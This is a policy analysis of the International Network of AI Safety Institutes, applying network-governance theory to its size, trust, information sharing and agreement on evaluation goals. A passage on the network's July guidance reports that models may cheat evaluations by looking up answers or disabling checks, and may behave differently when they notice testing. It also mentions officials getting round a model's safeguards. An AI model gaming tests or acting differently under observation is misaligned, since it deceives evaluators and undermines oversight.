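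Willem and Gemmel also found that all four networks with a government agency as a partner were ineffective. This is little reason to worry about the institutes, because those agencies were working with care providers that they might also fund or regulate, while the institutes deal with each other as equals. Moreover, 16 of the 22 networks were ineffective, so four picked at random would all be ineffective about a quarter of the time.

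Governments may also need arrangements that the three forms do not describe well. Van den Oord and colleagues discuss Kilfoyle and Richardson's study of the Universal Postal Union, through which countries coordinate their postal services. Its members make policy in a congress and standing committees, and a separate administrative body carries it out. Kilfoyle and Richardson named the policy-making bodies the "network constitutional organization". These bodies resemble the board that Provan and Kenis sometimes give a separate administrative body, but they form their own layer, through which the members keep control of policy.

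Success is also harder to measure. Researchers can compare a town's reading scores with those of similar towns, but there is only one network of AI safety institutes. Its main products so far are joint tests and agreed guidance, and nobody knows how much of this work the members would have done without it.

There is still good reason to use the theory, because some of Provan and Kenis's arguments do not depend on the kind of member. Ten governments have 45 pairwise relationships to maintain, as ten clinics do, and a member with no spare staff will struggle to organise a joint test whether it is a charity or an institute. Vasavada's explanation of the Indian result may also be relevant, because the institutes are very unequal. Japan's institute planned from the start to rely on partners' evaluations. A lead organisation might therefore emerge because some members depend heavily on others,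 and not because trust and agreement on goals are low.

### How much weight the four conditions can bear

The four conditions are best used as a checklist. They are sensible things to ask about in any network, and each comes with a plausible account of what may go wrong, but no one has established how often a mismatch between the conditions and the governance form leads to failure.

The argument about size is the most secure, because the number of pairs of members grows in the same way in any network. But the limit of six to eight members for shared governance is rough, and some of the Flemish networks that succeeded under shared governance had ten or more partners. A network of ten should therefore take more work to coordinate, but size alone does not rule out shared governance.

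The arguments about trust and goals are reasonable, but there is less evidence for them, and some of it is contradictory. Trust and goals are also harder to assess than the number of members. Studies of separate bodies support the prediction about skills, but there are few of them, and a body needs money before it can hire anyone.

The theory gives a fair reason to start with a form if all four conditions favour it, but it cannot settle the choice if they disagree. A small difference on one condition should not outweigh practical concerns such as who will pay. A network's age may also affect its results. The effective Dutch networks were all at least three years old, and Willem and Gemmel found no effective networks that were both large and young. The institutes launched their network in November 2024, so disappointing results now would not be strong evidence that they had chosen the wrong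 form.

The checklist is also better for spotting a form that doesn't suit a network than for predicting the effect of changing it. *Network Interventions* (2021) points out that Provan and Kenis explain which form suits which context but not how an intervention would alter a network's structure. If a network with little agreement on goals replaced shared governance with a secretariat, the staff might help the members agree, or the members might lose interest once someone else was doing the work. Van den Oord and colleagues advise managers to develop their form of governance slowly and deliberately, which seems wise given this uncertainty.

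## How many members there are and how far they trust each other

The institutes' network has ten members, and so 45 pairs, which puts it a little above the rough limit of six to eight members for shared governance. That count needs some adjustment, though, because the members do not all carry the same weight and seldom all have to agree.

### How many members have to agree

The ten members are nine countries and the European Union. One of the nine, France, is also an EU member state. The EU takes part through the European Commission's AI Office, and France through its own National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA). UK AISI lists France and the EU as separate members, and INESIA wrote its own contribution to the network's series on evaluation practice.

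There is no public sign that France always follows the Commission. If it did, the network would have nine independent voices and 36 pairs. The two bodies also have different jobs, since only the Office enforces rules on AI companies. How much the overlap matters depends on how the members make decisions. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, the network began with no formal leader and worked by consensus or by letting members opt in to each activity. A second European seat is a second chance to object when decisions need consensus, but it makes little difference when members can opt in.

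Members also differ in whether they have a working institute. In late 2024, CSIS noted that Kenya and Australia had not said whether they would set one up. Australia's was still being set up in May 2026, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). A government without an institute can approve a document but can hardly run a test, so fewer members do the technical work than have to approve it.

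Small teams have done much of the work so far. Groups of three institutes led both the first joint trial and the 2025 exercise on AI agents, and three members have only three relationships to manage among themselves. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, recommended making small teams a regular practice, with standing working groups for the network's permanent priorities and temporary ones for single projects, such as building a particular test. They feared that if all ten members tried to do everything together, the members would settle for whatever the least interested one could accept.

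The members' habit of working in groups of three reduces the problem of size, but working groups do not remove it. All ten members must still agree to any best-practice document that carries the network's name, however few of them drafted it, and somebody has to decide which groups to create and who should sit on them. Even so, ten members is only slightly too many for shared governance.

### Who might join

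The American announcement of the 2024 launch called the ten the "initial" members, which Adan and colleagues took as a hint that the network might grow. The obvious candidates are Germany and Italy. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists both among its eleven signatories, but they take part in the network only through the EU. Kenya, which had not signed, became the tenth member. If Germany and Italy joined separately, the network would have twelve members and 66 pairs of members, and four of the twelve would be the EU or its member states.

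India announced its own AI safety institute in January 2025 and hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, but it was still not on UK AISI's list of network members in July 2026. Adan and colleagues also mention that the United Arab Emirates develops AI close to the frontier but is outside the network.

China is the most important country outside the network, and the United States in particular has worried that it might misuse AI. When Adan and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute, but several Chinese organisations did similar work. The Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed research centre, built a widely used evaluation platform, and the China Academy for Information and Communications Technology, a think tank inside a ministry, also tests models. In February 2025 a group of existing Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as a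 counterpart to the foreign institutes.

CSIS argued that the network should be open to more countries because AI risks cross borders, but warned that a larger group would act more slowly and agree less easily. It suggested requiring applicants to first show a minimum level of expertise. Adan and colleagues mention another solution, in which one regional institute represents many countries, as the AI Office already does for most of the EU.

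If Germany, Italy, India and China all joined as full members, the network would have 14 members and 91 pairs of members, about twice as many pairs as it has now. Shared governance would then be clearly unsuitable because of the network's size alone.

### Core, associate and observer members

Just before the San Francisco launch, Adan and colleagues proposed three classes of membership in a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The classes would let the network admit more countries without giving each of them a vote.

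**Core members** would be countries with an established AI safety institute or its equivalent. They would vote on all decisions, lead the working groups and have access to everything the network shared. In return, they would have to host meetings and maintain strong cybersecurity.

**Associate members** would be countries that had only just begun work on AI safety. They could join working groups, see some of the shared material and attend discussions of decisions, but not vote. Adan and colleagues would also use this class for countries that have serious safety programmes but that core members do not want to work with closely.

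**Observers** could be other governments, international organisations, universities or companies. They would give expert advice on particular projects but have no formal part in decisions.

The scheme's advantage is that the number of members and the number of decision-makers can change separately. If the present ten became core members and admitted ten associates, the network would have 190 pairs of members but still only 45 pairs of voters. A strict entry test for the core could reduce the number of voters. In November 2024 it would probably have kept out Kenya and Australia, which had no institutes, leaving eight core members and 28 pairs of voters. This is only an illustration, because Adan and colleagues did not sort the existing members into classes.

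Taking away Kenya's vote would make decisions a little easier, but the main drawback is that it would make the network much less representative. Kenya is the only African member, and one of the network's stated aims is to include countries at all levels of development. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that formal membership classes might disappoint some countries and companies that expected a higher class than they got.

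They also saw the scheme as a way to deal with China. China could be an associate, free to cooperate where interests overlapped, while the core members kept some discussions to themselves. The British government did something similar at Bletchley in 2023, when it invited Chinese representatives to only some meetings. Or individual Chinese institutions could join as observers for a single project, and if the cooperation went badly, it would end with the project.

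The members do not seem to have adopted any of this. UK AISI's July 2026 list did not divide the ten members into classes. Companies and civil society groups attended the Seoul meeting much as observers would, so the members can apparently include outsiders without formal rules.

### Which members have ties with each other

No one has published a survey of trust among the institutes. The best available substitute is to count the pairs of members that have made agreements or worked together. Dividing that count by the 45 possible pairs gives a rough trust density.

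The oldest tie is between the UK and the US, who signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and share information across all their activities, as far as their laws and contracts allowed. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* presents staff exchanges as part of the deal, but the British summary commits the institutes only to "explore" them. In November 2024 the institutes published the results of a joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had run before Anthropic released the model. The test is stronger evidence of trust than the memorandum, because both institutes had to handle a company's unreleased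 product.

CSIS reported in 2024 that the US had begun a dialogue with the EU AI Office on developing evaluation tools, that the UK had partnerships with Canada and France, and that the EU and Japan planned to cooperate. The UK and Singapore signed an agreement in November 2024. It builds on existing exchanges between the two countries' institutes, according to *New Singapore UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance*, published by Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information.

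Three more agreements came in 2026. Australia and Canada signed one in March, building on work they had led together on AI-generated content. Australia and the UK signed another in May, covering joint research and support for the network. In July the Canadian and South Korean institutes agreed to exchange information on risks, methods, tools and evaluations, according to Canada NewsWire's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026).

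The table sorts the ties from the strongest evidence to the weakest. Each density includes all the rows above it.

| Evidence of a tie | Pairs | Running total | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, partnership or formal dialogue on AI safety | UK–US, US–EU, UK–Canada, UK–France, UK–Singapore, Australia–Canada, Australia–UK, Canada–South Korea | 8 | 0.18 |
| Led one of the network's joint tests together | US–Singapore, UK–Japan, Singapore–Japan | 11 | 0.24 |
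| Announced plans to cooperate | EU–Japan | 12 | 0.27 |
| Agreement between national standards bodies only | South Korea–Singapore, South Korea–UK, South Korea–Australia, Singapore–Australia, Singapore–Canada | 17 | 0.38 |

*5 nations sign AI alliance pact to shape global tech rules* (Jhoo, 2026) reports the June 2026 pact behind the last row, signed by the standards authorities of South Korea, Singapore, the UK, Australia and Canada. Five members make ten pairs, five of which already appear in the rows above. These authorities are not the AI safety institutes, so the row is better evidence of relations between the countries than of trust between the testing bodies. The second row, with eleven pairs and a density of about 0.24, is the most reasonable estimate.

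The ties are also very unevenly spread. The UK is part of six of the eleven. The US, Canada and Singapore have three each, Japan and Australia have two each, the EU, France and South Korea have one each, and Kenya has none. Without the UK, the remaining nine members would have five ties among 36 pairs, a density of 0.14.

### Why documented ties are a poor measure of trust

Governments can easily sign an agreement that commits them to little, such as the *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026). It creates no legally binding obligations and provides no money, and each side pays its own costs. Either government can leave with six months' notice. The two did promise to name the officials in charge within 30 days and to write a joint work plan within 180 days. That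 work plan would be better evidence than the memorandum of whether the two institutes trust each other.

The table also counts old agreements without accounting for changes of government. Both governments that signed the UK–US memorandum have since lost power, and so has the US administration that began the dialogue with the EU.

The estimate may also be too low. Some pairs have little need for a memorandum. France and the Commission already cooperate through the EU, and the table does not list them as a pair. The US, the UK, Canada and Australia all belong to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance. Its members trust each other with far more sensitive material than AI test results, yet the table shows no direct tie between the US and either Canada or Australia. Adding these three pairs to the eleven would give 14, or a density of 0.31. Some institutes may also work together without announcing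 it.

A tie also doesn't show what kind of trust lies behind it. Two institutes may be willing to run the same test on a public model but unwilling to show each other a company's trade secrets. The density therefore depends heavily on what the members want to share. Every member trusts every other enough to attend the same meetings, so by that standard the density would be 1. For the most sensitive material, it would probably be lower than any figure in the table.

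### What members would have to trust each other with

In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), Lara Thurnherr of King's College London considers what the two leading institutes should pass on to the other members. Both are in countries with frontier AI companies, so they learn things that the others cannot easily find out.

Thurnherr sees three reasons for the British and American institutes to share with the other members. If institutes agree on standards, companies do not have to satisfy different demands in each country and have less reason to move to wherever the rules are weakest. Openness also shows the other members that the two institutes take their position seriously, which makes later cooperation more likely. Finally, both institutes have limited staff, so they benefit if others can take on part of the research.

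She weighs this against two main dangers. The institutes depend on companies' goodwill, and a company whose secrets leaked might stop cooperating. Leaks could also help rival states catch up or help criminals misuse a model. Safety research is also often hard to separate from research that makes AI more capable. For example, testers measuring whether a model could help with a cyberattack have to find ways of drawing that ability out, and an attacker could use the same methods.

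She first asks whether sharing a piece of information would do some good. She then asks whether it contains sensitive or proprietary material, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. If the answer to both of the last two questions is no, the institutes should share it. If either answer is unclear, they should decide case by case. If either is yes, they should keep it from the network for now, though they might still share it with a trusted ally. This test gives the following result for fourteen kinds of information.

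| Thurnherr's advice | Kinds of information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons on running an institute, evaluation standards, risk management standards, evaluation software, definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Early research results, risk estimates and forecasts, detailed evaluation methods, results of pre-release tests once the model is out, results of post-release tests |
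| Keep from the network for now | Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, results of pre-release tests before the model is out, access to unreleased models, proprietary information such as model weights |

Members should share several kinds of material by default. Lessons on building up an institute, and lists of its open research questions, help newer members avoid repeating work. Agreement on evaluation standards, which cover which models to test and how, would help members understand each other's results. Risk management standards are similar, though Thurnherr thinks each country should decide for itself how much risk is acceptable. Evaluation software, such as the UK institute's Inspect, lets others start testing sooner. Definitions of an AI incident would have to settle how much damage counts and what it means for an AI system to cause it, and they would make it easier to set up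 an international incident reporting system later.

Institutes should decide case by case what to share with other members. Early research results could save others from duplicating an experiment, but they may also help a developer build a stronger system. A forecast that future models will be good at a certain kind of misuse helps governments prepare, but criminals could also use it to choose which models to steal. Detailed evaluation methods would let more institutes run serious tests and would give an attacker instructions. With test results, the amount of detail matters most. Full results would help all members understand the most advanced models, but the developer might resent the institute for passing them on, even after the model's release.

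Institutes should keep some information and access from the network for now. A detailed report of a cyberattack on an AI company could reveal weaknesses that let someone else steal its models, although Thurnherr thinks a less detailed version might be safe to share. Results from before a model's release could reach the developer's competitors. So could access to the unreleased model and, above all, its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and let anyone who has them run it.

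The fourteen kinds do not include classified material. Adan and colleagues thought that methods for testing national security risks might be best confined to institutes whose governments already share intelligence and have the facilities to protect it. The agreement between Australia and Canada expressly excludes classified material, although both countries belong to the Five Eyes. Any exchange of classified material would have to go through other channels.

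Adan and colleagues also advised against giving the whole network access to unreleased models. Companies would probably rather choose which institutes to deal with than deal with every member. One member, the AI Office, is a regulator, and the network cannot pressure a company that refuses access. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* similarly suggests that the AI Office may struggle to win companies' trust while it enforces rules on them. That worry is more serious now that the Office can impose fines. A company that gave an unreleased model to another institute would want to be sure that the Office would not get the results and use them as evidence against it.

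Thurnherr's classification is a set of judgements, and she marks many of the risks and benefits as unclear. She expects it to need frequent revision, partly because her argument depends on institutes having to ask companies for cooperation. Still, it explains why low trust has done the network little harm so far. The members have agreed on evaluation standards and run joint tests, at least one of them on a model that anyone could download. Nearly all of this involves the kinds of information that she would have institutes share by default, which doesn't require members to trust each other very much.

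Some members favour more openness than others. In its contribution to the network's series, the Canadian institute argued for as much transparency as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, withholding only sensitive details such as test questions on chemical or biological weapons and methods for getting round a model's safeguards. This is close to Thurnherr's position, and it came from a member that would often be the one receiving the information.

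### What has raised and lowered trust

Before 2026, the members' record of cooperation was mildly encouraging. They continued their joint tests through a change of government in Washington, and at San Diego in December 2025 they agreed to put more effort into their shared work on measurement. NIST (2026) also wrote in its account of that meeting that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. This was unsurprising, since all the institutes work for their governments, but it may make partners slightly more wary of American proposals.

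The first serious shock came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took them offline to comply (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The department acted after officials had reportedly found ways round the models' safeguards (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). The ban applied to allies as well as rivals, and within days Downing Street was lobbying the White House for an exemption (Ingham, *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*, 2026). The British government cannot have learned much about CAISI's attitude from the episode, but it did learn that a long partnership between the institutes would not automatically protect it from such a ban.

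In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to UK AISI. It had never bypassed the institute before, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). British officials suspected that the American government was involved, according to *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026). Dacombe described the institute's early access as a form of patronage that lasted only as long as American companies and the American government were willing to provide it.

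Anthropic and OpenAI released new models on 22 September. Kelly (2026), citing Politico, reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the British institute until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which is not part of CAISI. A senior US official defended it on the grounds that "they're American companies" and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model. But Kelly notes that the British institute had typically tested models before their release, which is hard to reconcile with such a policy. Perhaps the policy was newer than the official implied, or the US had applied it loosely until then.

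On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had backed down and American companies could again give the UK early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the companies had not commented at the time. If the report is right, the restriction lasted less than three weeks after it became public.

The reversal restored the UK's access, but probably not all of the trust. The UK–US tie is the oldest and best documented in the network, yet an office outside both institutes could suspend the most valuable part of it with a request to two companies. Thurnherr had treated the UK and the US as two privileged institutes deciding what to give the others, but in September the UK was in the same position as the others.

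Relations between the remaining members, by contrast, improved. All three new agreements in 2026 were between members other than the US, and two of them came before the June ban, so the ban can't be the only reason for them.

Some members are also building their own relationships with American companies. South Korea's institute signed an agreement with OpenAI in June 2026, after the US, UK and Japanese institutes had done so, according to The Korea Times (2026). Digital Today (2026) reported a Korean agreement with Anthropic to cooperate on evaluating models and agents. Japan's agreements with the two companies are more modest. Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025) describes an exchange of information on evaluation methods and does not mention access to models. Its *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026) describes an exchange of views on safety evaluations and cybersecurity. If these relationships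 deepen, Japan and South Korea will depend less on what the British and American institutes choose to pass on. That might make the members more equal, but it would not give them more reason to trust each other.

### Which forms size and trust favour

Trust among the ten members looks thin and centres on the UK. By a rough estimate, 24% of member pairs have a tie (a density of 0.24), and a more generous count would raise this to 30% or 40%. Even 40% would be far from the widespread trust that Provan and Kenis expect shared governance to need.

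In the theory, a lead organisation suits a network with a moderate number of members, which ten presumably is, and with thin trust that centres on one of them. On these two conditions, the theory favours leadership by the UK. The UK already has ties with six of the other nine members, all except the EU, South Korea and Kenya, and it does have a standards agreement with South Korea. No other member has nearly as many ties. The US has more of the companies and models that the network cares about, but it has only three documented ties, and its behaviour in 2026 gave the others reason to be careful.

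The UK would still be vulnerable as leader, because much of its standing comes from early access to American models, which the American government has shown it can interrupt. A separate administrative body would not have this weakness in the same form, because it would not need privileged access of its own. But the members supervising it would need a moderate level of trust in each other, which they may not have yet.

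Ten members is only slightly too many for shared governance, and their joint work so far has required little trust. If they keep writing guidance and testing public models, they can probably run the network together even though they do not trust each other much. If they want to exchange the results of tests on unreleased models, they will need either much more trust or an arrangement in which only a few of them hold sensitive material.

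## How far the members agree on goals

Members may share a purpose even if they barely trust each other, but Provan and Kenis's condition also covers agreement on method. All ten members could want safer AI, for example, and still disagree about which dangers to test for, how to test for them or what a government should do with the results.

The members have also changed how they describe their goal. They launched the network to promote AI safety, and a year later they renamed it after the science of measurement. How far they agree depends on which goal one means.

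### What changed when "safety" left the name

The November 2024 mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes is about safety throughout, and the word appears sixteen times in the short text, counting the title. The network described its members as technical organisations that aimed to advance AI safety, help governments and society understand the risks, and suggest solutions "in order to minimize harm".

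The UK government's December 2025 announcement of the network's new name contains the word "safety" only in the old name and does not mention risk or harm. The stated aim is to build internationally recognised ways of measuring what advanced AI can do. The government argued that public trust is vital if people are to adopt AI, and that adoption will bring innovations, jobs and business opportunities.

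Some of the evidence suggests a retreat from safety. The American and British institutes had dropped the word from their names earlier in 2025, and Hersey and Yoo presented the network as the latest body to follow when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes the renaming as a change of mandate too. In 2024 the members wanted shared approaches to interpreting test results, but the network's July guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), leaves interpretation out. In the mission statement they also promised a common understanding of "mitigations", the measures that reduce a risk, but neither of the network's two joint documents since the renaming covers them.

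There is also a good case that the members settled on a narrower goal that all ten could share. The network was technical from the start, and testing was already one of its four areas of work. Safety depends on measurement, since nobody can limit a dangerous ability without finding out whether a model has it. Five of the members' institutes, those of Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, still have "safety" in their names, which would be odd if the members had agreed to abandon the subject. When the American institute lost the word from its name in June 2025, MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission.

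Risk assessment is a useful test of the two readings. Before the launch in 2024, the European Commission announced that the members would endorse a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI. The EU AI Office had coordinated the statement with the UK. In February 2026 the members listed as an open question whether evaluations should use risk models at all. A risk model is a theory of how what a test measures could lead to real harm. For example, an AI model that finds weaknesses in software might let an unskilled criminal break into a hospital's computers.

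The two positions are compatible, although this looks like a step backwards. Someone can agree on how to assess risk and still think that many evaluations, such as a comparison of two models' knowledge of science, need no theory of harm. The network's published work has changed less than its vocabulary, since members ran joint tests before the renaming and have written about testing since. They seem to have given up, at least for now, on agreeing what test results mean and what to do about them. That is a loss for safety, though they had made little visible progress towards such agreement by December 2025.

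### Eight points of agreement

The consensus document of February 2026 contains eight points, which UK AISI introduces as a list that is not exhaustive. Five of them are about running an evaluation:

- Evaluators should decide in advance what they are testing for.
- They should set up the model to suit that purpose, because measuring the best it can do takes different prompting from measuring how it performs in ordinary use.
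- They should check the quality of their work, for example by reading transcripts, even when money is short.
- They should estimate how uncertain the results are and make the test conditions realistic.
- They should consider different languages and cultures, because a safeguard may work differently from one place to another.

The other three are about reporting. Evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, describe each evaluation separately, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists.

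In the Canadian contribution to the members' series on evaluation practice, ISED illustrates uncertainty with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of scores to expect from similar sets of questions, runs from 74 to 89 percent. If another model answers 87 correctly, its range overlaps with the first model's, and the difference may be due to chance. Two institutes that ignored this could rank the same models differently and each believe the other had made a mistake.

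Few specialists would dispute any of the eight points, and none of them identifies a dangerous ability or sets a limit on acceptable risk. The agreement is therefore real but not very demanding. The members may also see its scope differently. NIST published the document under a title that limits it to automated evaluations, while UK AISI's title refers to AI evaluations in general.

Agreeing on a principle also does not oblige a member to act on it. By November 2026 the American body had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026), and Congress had been asking since August why its reports on the safety of AI systems were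 no longer public. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. The centre could still be following the network's advice on methods internally, but nobody outside the government can repeat its tests without seeing the reports.

### Five open questions

The February document also lists five questions that the members had not settled. These came out of discussions with AI companies in San Diego, so they do not only reflect disagreements among the ten governments. By the end of July 2026, several members had written papers on the questions.

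| Open question | What a member has proposed | What is still unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Should evaluations use risk models? | The EU AI Office's Safety Unit has written about which risks an evaluation tests for | The July guidance allows theories of threat as one kind of evidence but does not require them |
| What should evaluators with little money or time do first? | France: ask what decision the result will inform, then start with light tests | Which steps matter most, and whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice |
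| What should evaluators publish? | Canada: publish by default and hold back only sensitive details | How many test questions to keep secret |
| How flexible should report templates be? | Canada: use templates, but let evaluators adapt them | How much they may adapt them |
| How should evaluators test whole AI systems? | Singapore: test the finished product in realistic conditions | How to compare results between products, and which tests suit each industry |

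The French proposal is the most practical. UK AISI summarises it as advice to ask who will use a result and which findings would change what they do next. An evaluator who cannot answer these questions has probably chosen the wrong test. Evaluators can use a risk model when following this advice, but they do not need one, because the decision might be which chatbot a ministry should buy.

The Canadian institute distinguishes between three audiences. The public should get enough to understand a result without learning how to misuse the model. Governments and other trusted bodies can receive more, under controls, and developers may need the full details to fix the problem. The institute names the network's members among the bodies that could receive methods for getting round a model's safeguards. It also recommends that evaluators keep some test questions secret, because companies may train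 later models on published ones, which would make the test useless.

Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) is about the difference between a model and a system, meaning a finished product built around a model. It explains that a model might invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot built on it might invent a refund policy, and an agent might pay out the wrong refund. Each of these failures needs a different test, so a good score on a general benchmark does not prove that a product is fit for use.

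The same paper comes closer than the network's joint documents to saying how safe a system must be. It recommends that evaluators list the failures that are unacceptable however well the system does otherwise, and retest until none of them occurs. For everything else, they can compare the system with an earlier version, a similar product or a person doing the same job. The paper does not name the unacceptable failures, because they depend on the product and its industry's rules.

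The July guidance is far more detailed than the February consensus but narrower in scope. It covers automated tests that put existing questions to a model, mainly tests of ability. It leaves out attempts to get round a model's safeguards, tests of agents, and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also leaves out human uplift studies, which measure whether AI makes people better at a task than they would be with, for example, only an internet search. These tests are among the most important for anyone worried about misuse or about AI acting against its users' wishes.

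The members chose automated tests because new evaluators are likely to begin with them, and the members may cover the omitted subjects later, so the omissions don't amount to a refusal to deal with safety. The guidance also warns about two problems that matter greatly to safety researchers. A model may cheat, for example by searching for the answers online or disabling a check that it would otherwise fail. It may also notice that someone is testing it and behave differently, and evaluators cannot rule this out just because the model does not mention it.

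The open questions suggest that members agree on what makes a test rigorous but disagree about what the test is for. An evaluator testing whether a model could help build a weapon needs a risk model and has good reason to keep the test questions secret, while one testing whether a hospital's chatbot gives sound advice in Malay needs realistic conversations and can publish nearly everything.

### Ten members with different jobs

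Even if all ten members ran the same test on the same model and agreed that it was alarmingly good at cyberattacks, they could still have no common response. The EU AI Office could use its legal powers to make the developer reduce the risk. The American centre could only raise the matter under a voluntary agreement, although the White House might also apply pressure. Other members could warn the businesses that use the model.

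The EU AI Office needs evaluations as evidence. According to the European Commission, it employs more than 125 people in six units, including one for AI safety and another for regulation and compliance. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that AI companies still partly decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible. International agreement on evaluation could also help by giving the Office a standard that did not come from the companies.

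The Office has gone further than the network on the open question of risk models. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* announces a contract to develop risk models and evaluations that will support enforcement of the AI Act. The Office also helped write a paper on how to learn about risks without overburdening companies, according to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026). The paper's question resembles the French one about priorities, but the answer could affect what the law requires of companies.

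The US centre's remit has been fairly stable since June 2025. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research, much as the Commerce Department did when it created CAISI. The original remit, as SSTI reported it, included voluntary agreements with developers and tests of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. These risks overlap with EU and UK concerns. But NIST also said in February 2026 that the centre takes part in the network to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. The 2024 mission statement contains no such national aims.

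The UK's institute has a similar interest in security. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note on its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Its tests had covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons from the beginning, so the renaming probably changed its emphasis more than its methods.

Singapore's interests are broader. Singapore AISI's *About Us* prioritizes testing AI agents and testing AI in different languages and cultures, and also includes studies of how AI affects people, including emotional dependency. The institute has translated safety tests with Japan, checked with Canada whether AI judges score consistently across languages, and tested with South Korea whether agents leak data during routine tasks. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the Japanese and South Korean institutes also held their first joint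 technical workshop in October 2026, with 30 participants.

These projects add three pairs (Singapore–Canada, Singapore–South Korea and Japan–South Korea) to the eleven documented ties used to estimate trust density. The density rises from 0.24 to 14/45, or about 0.31, which is still low. None of the three pairs includes the UK or the US, so members with similar interests are starting projects without waiting for the network's two best-known institutes.

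Members with different mandates can still cooperate, but the differences limit what they can usefully do together. *Looking ahead* (2025), an Oxford paper on the EU AI Office and the British institute, proposes closer cooperation on some tasks than on others. The two bodies would work together most closely on developing standards and on international meetings. They would coordinate some evaluations, for example by using consistent measures. On risk monitoring and incidents, where their mandates and definitions differ, they would mainly keep each other informed. The paper suggests that other members could use the same approach. It lists standards among the easiest subjects for cooperation, and the network has made the most progress there.

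Even measurement is not entirely neutral. The July guidance notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to meet standards of validity and reproducibility. When dealing with an American company, the AI Office could one day cite guidance that the American centre helped to write. This has caused no public dispute so far, but it gives the US a reason to be careful about more specific guidance.

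### Did the Paris summit damage the network?

Governments disagreed openly about AI policy in February 2025, when the US and the UK declined to sign the closing statement of the AI Action Summit in Paris. France, which hosted the summit, and the EU both signed it. The British institute changed its name the same week.

There is no sign that the refusal interrupted the network's work. Members met in Vancouver later that year, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources still described the network's purpose as advancing AI safety science. Joint tests and meetings continued, with the US and the UK in leading roles. The refusal may have made it easier to drop "safety" from the network's name ten months later, but no published evidence connects the two. The episode suggests that testing bodies can keep working together when their governments disagree, at least while the work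 is technical.

### How high is the consensus?

No one has surveyed the members about their goals. Their joint documents include only what all of them were willing to publish, so judgements based on these documents are likely to overstate agreement.

Consensus on measurement science looks moderately high. All ten members want better and more comparable tests, and they agree on the general principles. Their separate papers build on one another, and the Canadian paper refers readers to the French, Singaporean and European contributions. The consensus seems to fall short of high because the members have postponed the more contentious kinds of test and have not settled how much to publish. The American centre's silence also casts some doubt on how firmly it holds to the principle of transparency.

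Consensus on safety policy looks moderately low. Several members worry about the same dangers, especially cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the members have not agreed on how much risk is acceptable, whether governments should be able to stop a release, or what a company must do after a bad result. The EU has answered some of these questions in law. The US has preferred voluntary agreements, backed by informal pressure, and it wants the network to serve national aims that some other members may not share.

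The two judgements lead to different forms of governance in Provan and Kenis's theory, though neither form requires one member to overrule the others. Moderately high consensus suits a separate administrative body, whose staff could work through the remaining differences with members, for example by drafting a report template and revising it until all ten could use it. Shared governance would be enough if agreement on measurement is a little stronger than it looks, or if the members keep to subjects where they agree strongly.

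A lead organisation suits a network with moderately low consensus on goals, but no member seems well placed to lead work on safety policy. American companies build many of the models that members want to test, but a network under American leadership might do little to restrain those companies. The EU has the strongest legal powers, but the US would be unlikely to accept its lead. The UK has the most ties with other members but no power over the leading developers. Any government is also free to leave the network, and may do so if it only partly shares the leader's goals.

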